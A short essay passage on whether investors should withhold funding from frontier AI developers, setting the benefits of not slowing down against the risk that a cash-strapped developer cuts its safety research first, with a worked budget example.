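Some people think investors should keep funding frontier AI. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argued in 2026 that companies should get the engineering right and let independent evaluators question them instead of slowing down, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Huang has a financial interest because Nvidia sells the chips, but someone with no stake could agree with him because slowing down would also delay any benefits from AI. Patients waiting for better treatments might be among those harmed by the delay.

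Hartzmark and Shue found that polluting firms become dirtier when financing gets more expensive, and AI developers might similarly cut back on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes safety research as costly upfront and useful to competitors as well as the company that funds it, so developers tend to do too little of it. A developer short of cash would have reason to cut this research before the work that wins customers. Suppose it spends $50 billion on new models and $2 billion on safety research, and lenders withdraw $2 billion. It could cut all its work by about 4%, or it could keep the models on schedule and cancel the safety research entirely. The second choice would be tempting if rivals were close behind.

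This objection is strongest against the most likely kind of refusal, in which a few institutions leave and the developer has slightly less money. It is weaker against loans with conditions, because a lender could require the developer to keep its safety spending and its outside evaluators. It is also weaker against a refusal large enough to stop a new model, though the figures above suggest that only chip and cloud suppliers could refuse on that scale, and they have the most to lose.
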